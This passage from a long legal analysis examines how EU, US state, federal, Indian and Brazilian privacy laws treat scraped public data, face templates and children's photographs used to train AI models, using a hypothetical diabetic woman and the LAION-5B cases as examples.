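The derogation cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees, published on 25 June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In early October, the member states were nearing agreement, but the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

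The AI half of the package took 81 days to go from provisional agreement to entry into force. So even if Parliament and the Council settled the GDPR half soon after February, the new derogation would probably not apply before summer 2027. Until then, a developer that finds a diagnosis in its corpus can rely only on the current Article 9, the EDPB's draft and two conflicting German rulings.

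## One scraped profile under US state privacy laws

In Europe, a diagnosis stays protected after someone posts it online. Most US state privacy laws exclude publicly available information, so they impose no duties on a company for the public information it copies. Any dispute is then about what counts as public.

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has a public social network profile that shows her full name, a clear photograph of her face, her town and a sentence about her diagnosis. A large company that has never dealt with her copies the page to train an AI model. The company's legal duties to her depend on where she lives, and in some states on whether she or her sister wrote the page.

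Her town makes little difference to the outcome, which depends on her diagnosis and her face. State laws that treat location as sensitive data cover only precise positions, which in Virginia means within 1,750 feet, and a town is far bigger than that.

### Illinois: when a photograph becomes a face scan

Illinois has no comprehensive privacy law, so no general statute there protects the sentence about diabetes. Clearview's opponents relied on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, which protects biometric identifiers, including a "scan of hand or face geometry". BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, so a company that only stores her picture needs no consent under the act.

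Defendants have tried to extend the exclusion to face templates. BIPA also protects a second category, biometric information, which means information based on an identifier and used to identify somebody. This category leaves out anything derived from the excluded items. Defendants argue that because photographs are excluded, a template calculated from a photograph must fall outside the law too.

Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that IBM made this argument in 2020 and Judge Charles Kocoras found it unpersuasive. A federal court in Seattle also held in 2021 that face scans made from photographs are biometric identifiers. The template is itself a scan of face geometry, which puts it in the first category, and that definition doesn't require the software to scan a living face. Otherwise a company could avoid BIPA by photographing its customers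 and then measuring the photographs.

Whether BIPA protects the woman thus depends on what the company's software does with her picture. Many developers process faces before training, if only to blur them. A recent ruling about Apple gives some idea of which kinds of processing the law covers. Apple's Photos app finds the faces in a user's pictures, cuts them out and calculates a "faceprint" for each to group pictures of the same person. Apple does not dispute that it never obtained written consent in Illinois.

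On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to end the case against Apple, rejecting only the claim that rested on the cropped pictures (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). A trial must decide whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person. A developer that locates a face to blur it is probably safe, since it does less than Apple's cropping step, but one that converts each face into numbers to find duplicates of the same person is taking a real risk.

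In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states decided a case on the second of those trial questions. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software calculated numbers from his face to check whether he matched a user. The court ruled for Meta because those numbers could not identify him. A developer that keeps templates without names could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing in the woman's case, because her name is next to her picture.

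### Consent and damages in Illinois

Before a company obtains someone's face template, BIPA requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting the template, for what purpose and for how long, and to get a written release. This applies to any "private entity", including an individual or an association, with no minimum size and no exemption for nonprofits. BIPA also has no exception for public data, so it makes no difference whether the woman or her sister posted the photograph. Even with a signed release, the company could not sell the template. A scraper can hardly collect releases, so in practice it cannot lawfully make templates of the faces on the pages it copies.

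BIPA allows damages of $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court made the potential damages much larger by holding that every scan of the same person was a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, had estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints.

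The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover once. If the company negligently made templates from ten photographs of the woman, she could have claimed $10,000 under the old count but could claim only $1,000 now. Disclosure has a separate limit of one recovery for each recipient. If the company then sent her template to 20 customers, she could claim for the collection and 20 disclosures, or $21,000 in all.

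At $1,000 per person, a company with face templates of 100,000 Illinois residents would still be liable for $100 million. The amendment clearly covers a company that scrapes the profile in late 2026, but federal judges in Illinois disagreed about whether it also applied to scans made before the change.

### The lawsuits over IBM's face dataset

The company's best defence in Illinois is that the relevant events happened mainly outside the state. Illinois courts do not apply a statute to conduct elsewhere unless its text clearly requires this, and BIPA's does not. So a plaintiff has to show that the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Illinois residents Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk brought five lawsuits that test this defence on facts similar to the woman's.

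From 2008 both men uploaded photographs to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. In 2014 its owner, Yahoo, released about 100 million Flickr pictures as a public dataset. Researchers at IBM in New York used one million of them to build a new dataset, Diversity in Faces. At the time, face recognition worked much better on light-skinned men than on anyone else, and the researchers wanted to help others measure how varied their own datasets were. They described each face in ten ways, including the distances between its features, its symmetry, its skin colour and a guess at the person's age. IBM then gave the dataset to researchers who filled in a questionnaire and promised not to identify anyone. The dataset contained 61 of Vance's nearly 19,000 public pictures and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669.

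In 2020 the two men sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained the dataset: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst. The fullest ruling is *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Two people working for Microsoft had downloaded the dataset in February 2019, but neither was interested in IBM's measurements. A contractor in Washington was testing a face recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of buying, and judged the pictures too poor. An intern in New York looked at the dataset for about half an hour and found that it lacked several pictures of the same person, which her experiment needed.

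The plaintiffs argued that they lived in Illinois, took and uploaded the photographs there, and were harmed there. They also argued that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in a Chicago data centre. Judge James Robart ruled for Microsoft. He reasoned that BIPA's consent rule concerns obtaining data, so storage in Chicago would not have been enough. He distinguished earlier cases against Facebook, Google Photos and Shutterfly because those companies had themselves collected pictures from people in Illinois and scanned them. In this case, Flickr, Yahoo and IBM had done the collecting and measuring.

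Amazon won for similar reasons. Google also won in 2024, when Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that the allegations, even if true, would not show a violation in Illinois, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database*. The parties agreed to end the suits against IBM and FaceFirst, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

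The courts have therefore protected companies that received the measurements, but no court has made a final decision on whether the company that made them broke the law. IBM also raised the territorial defence, but Kocoras thought it premature because he needed to know how much IBM had done in Illinois. The same defence failed at an early stage in the Clearview litigation, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had contracts with hundreds of Illinois organisations. A developer that makes templates of scraped faces in Oregon, and sells nothing in Illinois that uses them, has a much better chance of succeeding with this defence.

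This gives companies a reason to obtain face measurements from someone else instead of making their own. That is hard to reconcile with the text of BIPA, which forbids companies to capture or "purchase" biometric identifiers without consent.

### California: public pages and AI models

If the woman lives in California, the state's Consumer Privacy Act does not cover her own post. The act excludes information that a business "has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully made available to the general public" by the consumer or from widely distributed media. Her diagnosis would otherwise be sensitive, but under the act, publicly available information is neither sensitive nor personal.

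Her sister's post probably falls outside as well. The definition also covers information from a person the consumer disclosed it to, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. If the woman told her sister about the diabetes over dinner and did not ask her to keep it private, the company can argue that she set no restriction. Her lawyer could reply that a family dinner is a specific audience, and the text does not settle whether silence counts as permission.

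A stolen hospital record is not lawfully public, but the test still favours the company somewhat, because it depends on what the company had reason to believe. A paragraph from the record on an ordinary-looking blog might meet the test until someone tells the company where it came from.

Biometric information is the exception, because California does not treat it as publicly available if a business collects it without the consumer's knowledge. California's definition is broader than Illinois's. It includes images of a face from which software can extract a template, if the business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. The woman's photograph therefore counts as biometric information when a company puts it in a face-search database, but not when a company uses it to train an image generator. When it counts, she can find out what the company holds and limit some uses of it. Illinois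 would also require the company to get her permission in advance, but California does not.

AB 1008, passed in 2024, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Since the change took effect on 1 January 2025, a developer can no longer answer a request by arguing that its model contains only weights. Unlike the EDPB's test for anonymous models, California's wording doesn't specify how likely the output must be, so showing once that the model can produce the information may be enough.

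But the amendment did not change the exclusion. If the model repeats what the woman posted publicly, its output is still not personal information. The amendment helps people whose data reached the model from a private source, such as a conversation with a chatbot. It could also help when a company infers something new about someone. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that a company's own inferences about a consumer are personal information even when it drew them from public sources. The opinion does not bind courts, but under its reasoning, a company that used only the woman's public photograph and holiday posts to label her as probably diabetic would hold personal information.

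### Washington: health data and a stricter test

Washington has no comprehensive privacy law, but its My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers much more than hospitals. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health status, including a diagnosis. A company may collect such data only with consent or as needed to provide something the consumer requested, and the woman did not request the training of an AI model.

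Washington also excludes publicly available information, but only if two conditions both hold. The information must come from government records or widely distributed media, and the company must have a reasonable basis to believe that the consumer lawfully made it available to the general public. The woman's own post meets the second condition. It is less clear that the post meets the first, because the act does not explain whether a profile on a small forum is widely distributed media.

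The post by the woman's sister probably does not count as publicly available information in Washington, because the woman did not publish it herself. Washington's law has no equivalent of the California clause that covers information made public by someone the consumer disclosed it to. The company would need the woman's consent, and without it she could sue under the state's consumer protection law.

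The act's definition of consumer health data also includes health information that a company derives from other data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning", if the company uses it to link a person with a health condition. If the photograph the woman published shows a small device on her arm and software labels her as diabetic, the label is consumer health data that she did not publish.

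Biometric data also count as health data, and they never count as publicly available if a business collected them without consent. The definition of biometric data mentions images of a face from which software can extract a template. Read literally, this might cover almost any clear photograph with a name beside it. A company would argue that biometric data must first result from measuring or technically processing a person's characteristics, and that an ordinary photograph does not. The company's reading seems better, since the literal one would require consent for much of the ordinary web.

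Territorial limits are less of a problem under Washington's act than under Illinois's. The Washington act protects Washington residents and also people elsewhere whose health data a company collects in Washington, and it counts processing data as collecting it. A developer that trains a model in Washington on an Illinois woman's health data may therefore owe her duties under the act.

### Virginia's model and its local variations

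Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 was a model for many later state laws. It requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes a mental or physical health diagnosis. But the act does not count publicly available information as personal data, so that information cannot be sensitive data either. Information is publicly available if a business reasonably believes it was lawfully made public through widely distributed media, by the consumer, or by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. The act therefore does not cover either version of the profile. It would cover a post that the woman had shown only to friends, even if one of them copied it to an open page.

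Virginia also gives faces the least protection of the five states. Its definition of biometric data leaves out a photograph "or data generated therefrom". The argument that judges rejected in Illinois is therefore law in Virginia, and a template made from the woman's picture is not biometric data even if a company uses it to recognise her on the street. The company would not need her consent to make the template, but she could still argue that it is ordinary personal data, since nobody had published it, and ask the company to delete it.

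States that started from this pattern have since diverged. Quinlan counts Virginia itself among five states that recently amended their laws. Connecticut changed the scope of its public-data exclusion, effective 1 October 2026, and New Jersey has banned the sale of sensitive data, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026).

### Maryland: a ban that consent cannot lift

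Maryland's law is one of the strictest in the country. A company may collect or process sensitive data only if strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. Consent alone is not enough, and the law bans selling sensitive data. The law's requirements have applied to companies' processing since 1 April 2026. Fines can reach $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeated one, according to Langham (2026).

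People whose pages a crawler copies have not requested a product that strictly needs their diagnoses. If the ban applied to public pages, training on them would be unlawful, so the lawfulness of training depends on the exclusion. The text that the Maryland General Assembly (2026) enacted this year excludes information that a business "reasonably believes" a consumer or widely distributed media have lawfully made public. It also excludes information from a person to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience. Maryland therefore treats the two versions of the woman's profile as Virginia does.

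Maryland's wording may help her slightly more than Virginia's. In Virginia a business needs only a reasonable basis for the belief, but in Maryland it must actually hold the belief, and a company that copies a billion pages has no belief about any one of them. Its lawyers would reply that a reasonable belief about open social networks in general covers each profile on them. No court seems to have ruled on this.

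The exclusion covers government records only if the company obeys every condition the agency set when it supplied them, so a company that ignores a court registry's terms of use can lose it. The definition has no such rule for private websites, and a company does not lose the exclusion merely by ignoring a social network's robots.txt file.

The company may not make a face template that identifies the woman. Such a template is sensitive data, and Maryland does not treat biometric data as public if a business collected them without the consumer's knowledge. Since 1 July 2026, sensitive data have also included inferred data that indicate a sensitive characteristic. A company that labels the woman diabetic from her photograph has probably broken the law, though it could lawfully have copied her own sentence about her diabetes.

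Even if the page contains a leaked diagnosis, the company can argue that it is not consumer health data under Maryland's act. As first passed, the act defined consumer health data as data that a controller uses to identify someone's health status, and a developer that wants only a large amount of text does not use the page that way. This definition is close to the purpose test that the EU Court of Justice rejected.

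The table sets out the results for a company large enough for each statute to apply.

| State | Her own public post, used for training | Her sister's post, used for training | A face template that identifies her | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No general privacy law | No general privacy law | Needs her written release | Whether the company made a template, and where |
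| California | Outside the act | Probably outside, unless she restricted the audience | Inside the act if she did not know, but no prior consent needed | Reasonable belief that the page was public; use of the face to identify |
| Washington | Outside the act if the site is widely distributed media | Probably inside, so consent needed | Consent needed | Who published the diagnosis |
| Virginia | Outside the act | Outside, unless she restricted the audience | Ordinary personal data at most | Reasonable belief that the page was public |
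| Maryland | Outside the act | Outside, unless she restricted the audience | Prohibited, unless strictly necessary for a service she requested | Reasonable belief that the page was public; whether the company derived something new |

### Could federal law override the states?

By early December 2026, no federal measure had displaced these statutes. If passed, the SECURE Data Act, the House Republicans' privacy bill, would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and would not let individuals sue, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). The law firm Finnegan (2026) thinks the override may reach both BIPA and Washington's health data act. The bill also excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data, according to a summary by the National Association of Realtors.

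The woman in Illinois could then lose her claim over a face template and gain little protection for her diagnosis. But the bill was still in committee at the end of August, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors can introduce it again. However, the next House will have a Democratic majority, and Democrats have opposed replacing stronger state rules.

A parallel campaign targets state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of them. Neither the order nor the proposal is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues that neither the president nor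 the commission has the power to cancel state law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws. BIPA and the health data act should remain in force because they apply to any company that collects the data they cover. California's 2024 amendment mentions AI systems, but it only clarifies a definition in a general privacy law and creates no duty in any of those areas.

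### The case for exempting public data

The exclusion exists partly for constitutional reasons. The Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped states from punishing newspapers for printing truthful information that they obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), it protected a newspaper that had found a rape victim's name in a report in a police press room and published it. A law that stopped companies from collecting and passing on what anyone can read would face a similar challenge. Since the court's *Sorrell* ruling, data companies as well as newspapers could bring that challenge.

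There is also a practical argument for the exclusion. Without it, Maryland's rule would forbid a search engine to index a patient's own blog about diabetes unless she had requested the service, even if she wanted readers and consented to the indexing. The Alberta judge who struck down part of that province's definition of public information had much the same concern.

Researchers need public pages too. Hong and colleagues had to download millions of strangers' captions and images for their audit. If only website owners could grant access, a few large platforms would decide who can study or compete with them. The federal appeals court in San Francisco warned of such "information monopolies" in 2022, when it ruled for hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles.

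Opponents of the exclusion can address some of these concerns with narrower exemptions. California already protects certain noncommercial activities of the press, and Washington exempts some research that an ethics board oversees. A legislature could add search engines. But such lists favour established institutions. A freelance reporter or an amateur archivist would have to prove that an exemption applied, which the present exclusion does not require.

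### The case against, and some replies

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that the public availability of data should not exempt scrapers from privacy law. They find that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including transparency, consent and limits on new uses. The woman let strangers read her profile, but nobody told her that a company would copy it, keep it and train a model on it. Solove and Hartzog accept that scraping also makes web search, archives and research possible, so they want the law to distinguish scraping that serves the public interest from other scraping.

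US law has sometimes recognized a privacy interest in information that was already public. In 1989, a few months before the *Florida Star* ruling, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists. Most of the individual entries were public in a courthouse or a police station, but they were scattered and hard to find, so the court thought that a compiled record still threatened his privacy. This argument is stronger against a face database or a people-search site than against a language model, because a language model's training set isn't compiled by person.

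A public-interest test would be hard to apply because companies will describe almost any model as beneficial. A regulator that decides which collectors of public information deserve permission also comes closer to what the First Amendment forbids than one that enforces a flat rule requiring consent to face scans.

Hong and colleagues argue that privacy law is about the person whom the data describe, but someone else may have uploaded the data without that person's knowledge. They want a narrower definition of "publicly available" that would meaningfully limit AI built on indiscriminate scraping. Developers can reply that the statutes require a reasonable basis, not certainty, and that a company may judge pages by type. This reply is persuasive for profiles on a large open network, but much less so for an unsorted collection like CommonPool, because believing that most pages are lawful gives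 no reason to think that a picture of an unconscious child is lawful.

Legislatures can avoid part of the dispute by regulating what companies derive from public data rather than the copying itself. Illinois does this for faces, and Maryland and Washington now do it for inferences as well. These rules put little burden on search engines or reporters, because they seldom need to compute a face template or infer a diagnosis.

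They do nothing about the sentence the woman's sister wrote, because a model can repeat it without deriving anything. Washington's clause offers the most protection of the five here, since it lets companies use what people publish about themselves but not what others publish about them. That protection is weakened because a crawler usually cannot identify which sister wrote the page.

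## Children's photographs in training data and the limits of age rules

Nearly everything online about a two-year-old comes from a parent, a school or a photographer. Legislatures wrote most laws on children's data for cases in which a website collects data from a child who uses it. These laws therefore leave a large gap in protection for photographs of children that other people post and that end up in AI training sets.

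### Family photographs in LAION-5B

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, the dataset that also contained Lapine's surgical photographs. One of the 170 shows a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the data stored in the image file included both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital where their mother gave birth.

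A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described 190 more photographs. In one, two boys aged three and four hold paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch found no information about the boys elsewhere on the internet.

Human Rights Watch had looked at fewer than 0.0001% of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, or fewer than 5,850. There must be many more such pictures, but nobody can calculate how many from these figures because the organisation was looking for children from particular countries. Hong and colleagues could scale up their counts from CommonPool because they had a random sample.

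Some of the pictures came from family blogs and photo-sharing sites. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. Many did not turn up in an online search. One was a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", so it did not appear in YouTube's search results, but anyone with the link could watch it. The Court of Justice requires a clear choice to reach the general public before data count as manifestly made public, and it is hard to see posting an unlisted video as such a choice.

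LAION confirmed that the pictures were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also urged the children's guardians to take the pictures off the internet, much as its engineer had advised Lapine. The boys in the unlisted video could not have taken it down themselves, because somebody else had uploaded it.

LAION disputed that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim. Image generators do sometimes reproduce training pictures, but mostly those that occurred many times in the training set, so a family photograph that occurs once is unlikely to reappear. The captions remain a concern because anyone who downloaded the table could read the boys' names and the name of their preschool without using a model.

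### The withdrawal and the new version

LAION had already taken the dataset offline before Human Rights Watch contacted it. It did so after *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

LAION (2024) reports that it found the illegal links by comparing hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file and that work like fingerprints. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they already know about. LAION compared about 16 million of these with the hashes of its own entries and removed 2,236 matching links, without anyone there having to open an image.

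This works because experts have already examined and listed each illegal image. Nobody keeps a list of ordinary family photographs, and such a list would itself be a database of children. Human Rights Watch therefore had to find the pictures one by one and send LAION the 399 links. LAION removed every link that matched its dataset, although it said only some of the 399 led to private information. That distinction matters little under the GDPR, because a photograph of a recognisable child is personal data even if its caption adds no information.

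Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal. Its count of 720 children may be consistent with LAION's 399 links, since one photograph can show several children. It also reports that models trained on the old version cannot unlearn the pictures.

People who still have the old table can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that are missing from the new one. The comparison does not reveal which links led to illegal images, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. LAION can only urge people to delete the missing entries, and it does not know everyone who has a copy of the old table.

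### Why COPPA does not cover a parent's post

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires the operator of an online service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Parents can also see what the operator holds and have it deleted. These duties apply to operators of services directed to children, and to other operators who actually know they are collecting data from a child. Photographs of children count as personal information, so the pictures of children in LAION-5B are the kind of data the act protects.

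The difficulty is in the definitions. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, the government's online edition of the rule that implements the act, defines collection as gathering personal information "from a child by any means". Suppose the girl with epilepsy lives in Ohio. Her parent wrote the blog post, so a crawler that copies it gathers nothing from the girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, reads the definition this way in a related context. It does not regard a site as collecting personal information under the rule when the site learns a visitor's age from someone other than the child, such as another platform.

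An operator must also run a commercial website or online service and collect information from or about its users or visitors. An AI developer may run a chatbot, but the girl has never used it. Most nonprofits are also exempt, probably including Common Crawl.

A ten-year-old's posts on an open forum are a harder case, because the words come from a child and "by any means" is broad. The rule also treats a service as directed to children if it knows that it is collecting personal information "directly from users" of another child-directed service. The FTC's examples include advertising and social network plug-ins on children's sites. A developer that knowingly scraped a children's forum could argue that it copied the pages from the forum's server and collected nothing directly from the users. That argument seems right on the wording, though a court might be reluctant to accept it from a company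 that chose the forum because children wrote there.

The forum itself has duties under COPPA. Letting a child publish personal information counts as collecting it, unless the forum takes reasonable measures to delete such information from posts before they appear. The forum must tell parents in its notice if the public will be able to see what the child posts. But once a parent has agreed to public posting, COPPA does not require the crawler to get consent again.

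### What the amended rule adds

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the rule's first amendments since 2013. They took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

Personal information now includes any biometric identifier that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically or semi-automatically, such as a voiceprint or a face template. Companies had asked the FTC to cover only identifiers that they use for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because companies could then collect such data and keep it for later use. The GDPR bans processing biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, so the American rule is stricter on this point.

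An operator needs a parent's separate consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. A children's drawing app that wants to send voice recordings to an AI company for training must therefore ask the parent specifically about that, and it cannot exclude the child if the parent refuses.

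The separate consent covers only disclosure to others. If the app trains its own model, the parent's general consent may be enough if the notice explained this use. Either way, COPPA requires consent only for data that came from a child through the service. An AI company that obtains the recordings from the app depends on the parent's consent, but COPPA requires no consent if the company scrapes similar recordings from a parent's public video channel.

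### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Recent COPPA cases concern companies that collected data from their own users or viewers. On 31 December 2025 the FTC announced that a judge had approved a $10 million settlement with Disney. The FTC alleged that Disney had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, a label that switches off certain data collection and targeted advertising (National Law Review, *Court Approves Disney’s $10 Million FTC Settlement Resolving COPPA Enforcement Action*, 2026).

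The largest case of 2026 was against TikTok. On 21 August the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement of its claims that TikTok and its parent company ByteDance had violated COPPA. No court has found the companies liable. They would pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million if a court ended a 2019 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) that binds TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly.

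Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, quotes Judge George Wu's tentative view that without more details he could not tell whether ending the decree suited the change in circumstances. After a hearing on 21 September, he declined to end it on the department's request alone, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026), however, reports that he rejected the whole settlement. The accounts agree that the decree remains, which at least puts the last $100 million in doubt.

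Congress has considered extending the law to older children. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), a law firm overview, reports that a bill called COPPA 2.0 would protect everyone under 17. The Senate passed it unanimously on 5 March, but it had stalled in the House by the middle of the year. Raising the age would help teenagers who post for themselves, but would not by itself extend the law to photographs that parents post.

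### State laws and the "known child"

Many state privacy laws classify children's data as sensitive, often in wording that follows COPPA. In Virginia, sensitive data include personal data "collected from a known child", meaning a child under 13, and companies must handle them as COPPA requires. A company whose crawler copies a parent's post has not collected anything from the child and usually does not know that the page includes a child. Virginia's law also excludes publicly available information.

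Maryland protects a person's data if a company "knows or has reason to know" that the person is a child, regardless of who supplied the data. If the boys with the paintbrushes lived in Baltimore, a company could hardly deny that it had reason to know their ages, because the caption states them. But Maryland also excludes public information, so the company would argue that the preschool's page had made the caption public. Maryland's better wording would therefore help mainly with pictures that don't count as public information. An unlisted video might qualify, since its creator arguably restricted the audience.

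Illinois's biometric law protects children better than either of these statutes when a company makes a template of a child's face, even though the law does not mention children. The company needs a written release, which a parent or guardian must give for a small child, no matter who posted the photograph.

New York's Child Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 June 2025, covers users under 18. For children 12 and under, it refers to COPPA. For teenagers, a service may process personal data only with their informed consent or where this is strictly necessary for purposes listed in the law. The law protects users whom the service actually knows to be minors and users of services directed primarily to minors, so it does not protect a baby who merely appears in a hospital photograph.

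New York's law could still affect scraping, because a covered service may not allow other operators to collect minors' data through it unless the same conditions hold. A social network for teenagers that sold developers access to its posts would probably violate this rule. It is less clear whether a network "allows" collection by failing to block crawlers. If failing to block them counts, the law would require such sites to keep scrapers out, much as the *Russmedia* judgment does for advertisements that contain special categories of data.

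### What the GDPR offers these children

LAION is based in Germany, so the GDPR protects the Brazilian and Australian children too. The minimum age for consent in Article 8 does not help them, because LAION did not offer them a service or ask for their consent.

The balancing test under Article 6(1)(f) protects children more, because it applies before anyone complains and regardless of who posted the picture. LAION has a serious interest, since open datasets let researchers check each other's work. But it must also need the personal data to serve that interest. Researchers need pictures paired with descriptions, and a caption that replaced the boys' names with "two boys" would serve nearly as well. Many of these photographs had reached only a few people, so the families could hardly expect them to end up in a public dataset. The balance seems clearly to weigh against keeping a small child's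 name and preschool. It is less clear for an unnamed child in a carnival crowd, where the picture reveals little and the intrusion is slight.

The right to erasure can extend beyond the dataset itself. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made personal data public and must erase them has to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies deleted too. LAION's public appeal to users of the old dataset partly does this. LAION could do better with the new version, because people must state their affiliation before downloading it, so it should be able to contact them about later deletions.

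A request still depends on somebody finding the picture, and the Brazilian and Australian families had help from an organisation with the time to search.

### India and Brazil

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 looks stricter than the GDPR because it treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes a child's data, and prohibits targeted advertising to children. But the act does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public, and when that person is a child, the act's definition includes the parents.

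Together, these provisions seem to exempt the parent's blog post from the act entirely. A developer could train on the girl's name, face and diagnosis without asking anyone, because her parent made them public. If her school had posted the same photograph on its own initiative, the exemption would not apply and the developer would need a parent's consent. India's definition thus settles, in the company's favour, a question that the GDPR leaves open. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, the act's main duties apply from May 2027.

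Brazil's general data protection law already has an article on children. Hye Jung Han, who wrote the Human Rights Watch reports, told Fortune (2024) that the law prohibits processing a child's data without a guardian's consent. However, Brazil's data protection authority concluded in 2023 that companies may also rely on the law's other legal bases, as long as the child's best interests prevail.

Brazil passed a separate statute for children online in September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to digital products that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. These products must check ages more reliably, link the accounts of children under 16 to a guardian and refrain from profiling minors for advertising. A chatbot popular with teenagers would have to comply, but a crawler that copied the hospital photograph would not, because children do not use crawlers. The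 family would have to rely on the general law, which the authority also used when it made Meta leave minors' accounts out of its AI training.

### A corpus does not record ages

A developer that wanted to exclude every child from a web-scraped dataset would first have to identify the children, and such datasets don't record age. Some captions give a child's age, as with the boys in Perth, and words such as "preschool" or "my seven-year-old" are good clues, but most photographs come without such text.

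Software can estimate a person's age from a face, but not exactly. Suppose a program's estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of four years. If the developer discards every face with an estimated age below a cut-off c, the chance that it discards the face of a person of true age a is Φ((c − a) / 4), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The table shows the results for two cut-offs.

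| True age | Discarded with a cut-off of 18 | Discarded with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | over 99% |
| 16 | 69% | 99% |
| 20 | 31% | 89% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 11% |

The lower cut-off keeps nearly a third of the 16-year-olds. The higher one keeps very few, but it also discards most 20-year-olds and one in nine 30-year-olds. The filtering would disproportionately remove adults who look young for their age and, if the program makes larger errors for some ethnic groups, people from those groups. Small or blurred faces, which make up much of a web-scraped corpus, would increase the errors.

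Estimating ages also means analysing the face of every person in the corpus, adults included. Under the GDPR, an age estimate is probably not biometric data under Article 9, because its purpose is not to identify anyone. It is still further processing that needs a legal basis. In Illinois, the developer would risk a claim from everyone whose face geometry the software measured.

The FTC has faced the same conflict over website visitors. Its 2025 rule did not exempt photographs that a site takes to estimate a visitor's age. But Loeb & Loeb reports that in February 2026 the FTC said it would not take action under the rule against general-audience and mixed-audience sites that collect personal information only to check ages, provided they keep it secure and delete it afterwards. A developer could adopt the same limits for a corpus by deleting each age estimate as soon as it has decided whether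 to keep the picture.

Children in training photographs also grow up. CommonPool draws on web pages from 2014 to 2022, so a girl who was seven in a picture from 2014 is about 19 now, though a program that analyzes the picture would detect only a seven-year-old's face. COPPA defines a child as a person under 13, so it would no longer cover her. The GDPR does not settle whether the balancing of interests should treat her as a child or an adult. Her age in the picture seems more relevant to what she could have expected or prevented, and her current age to who should make a request on her behalf.

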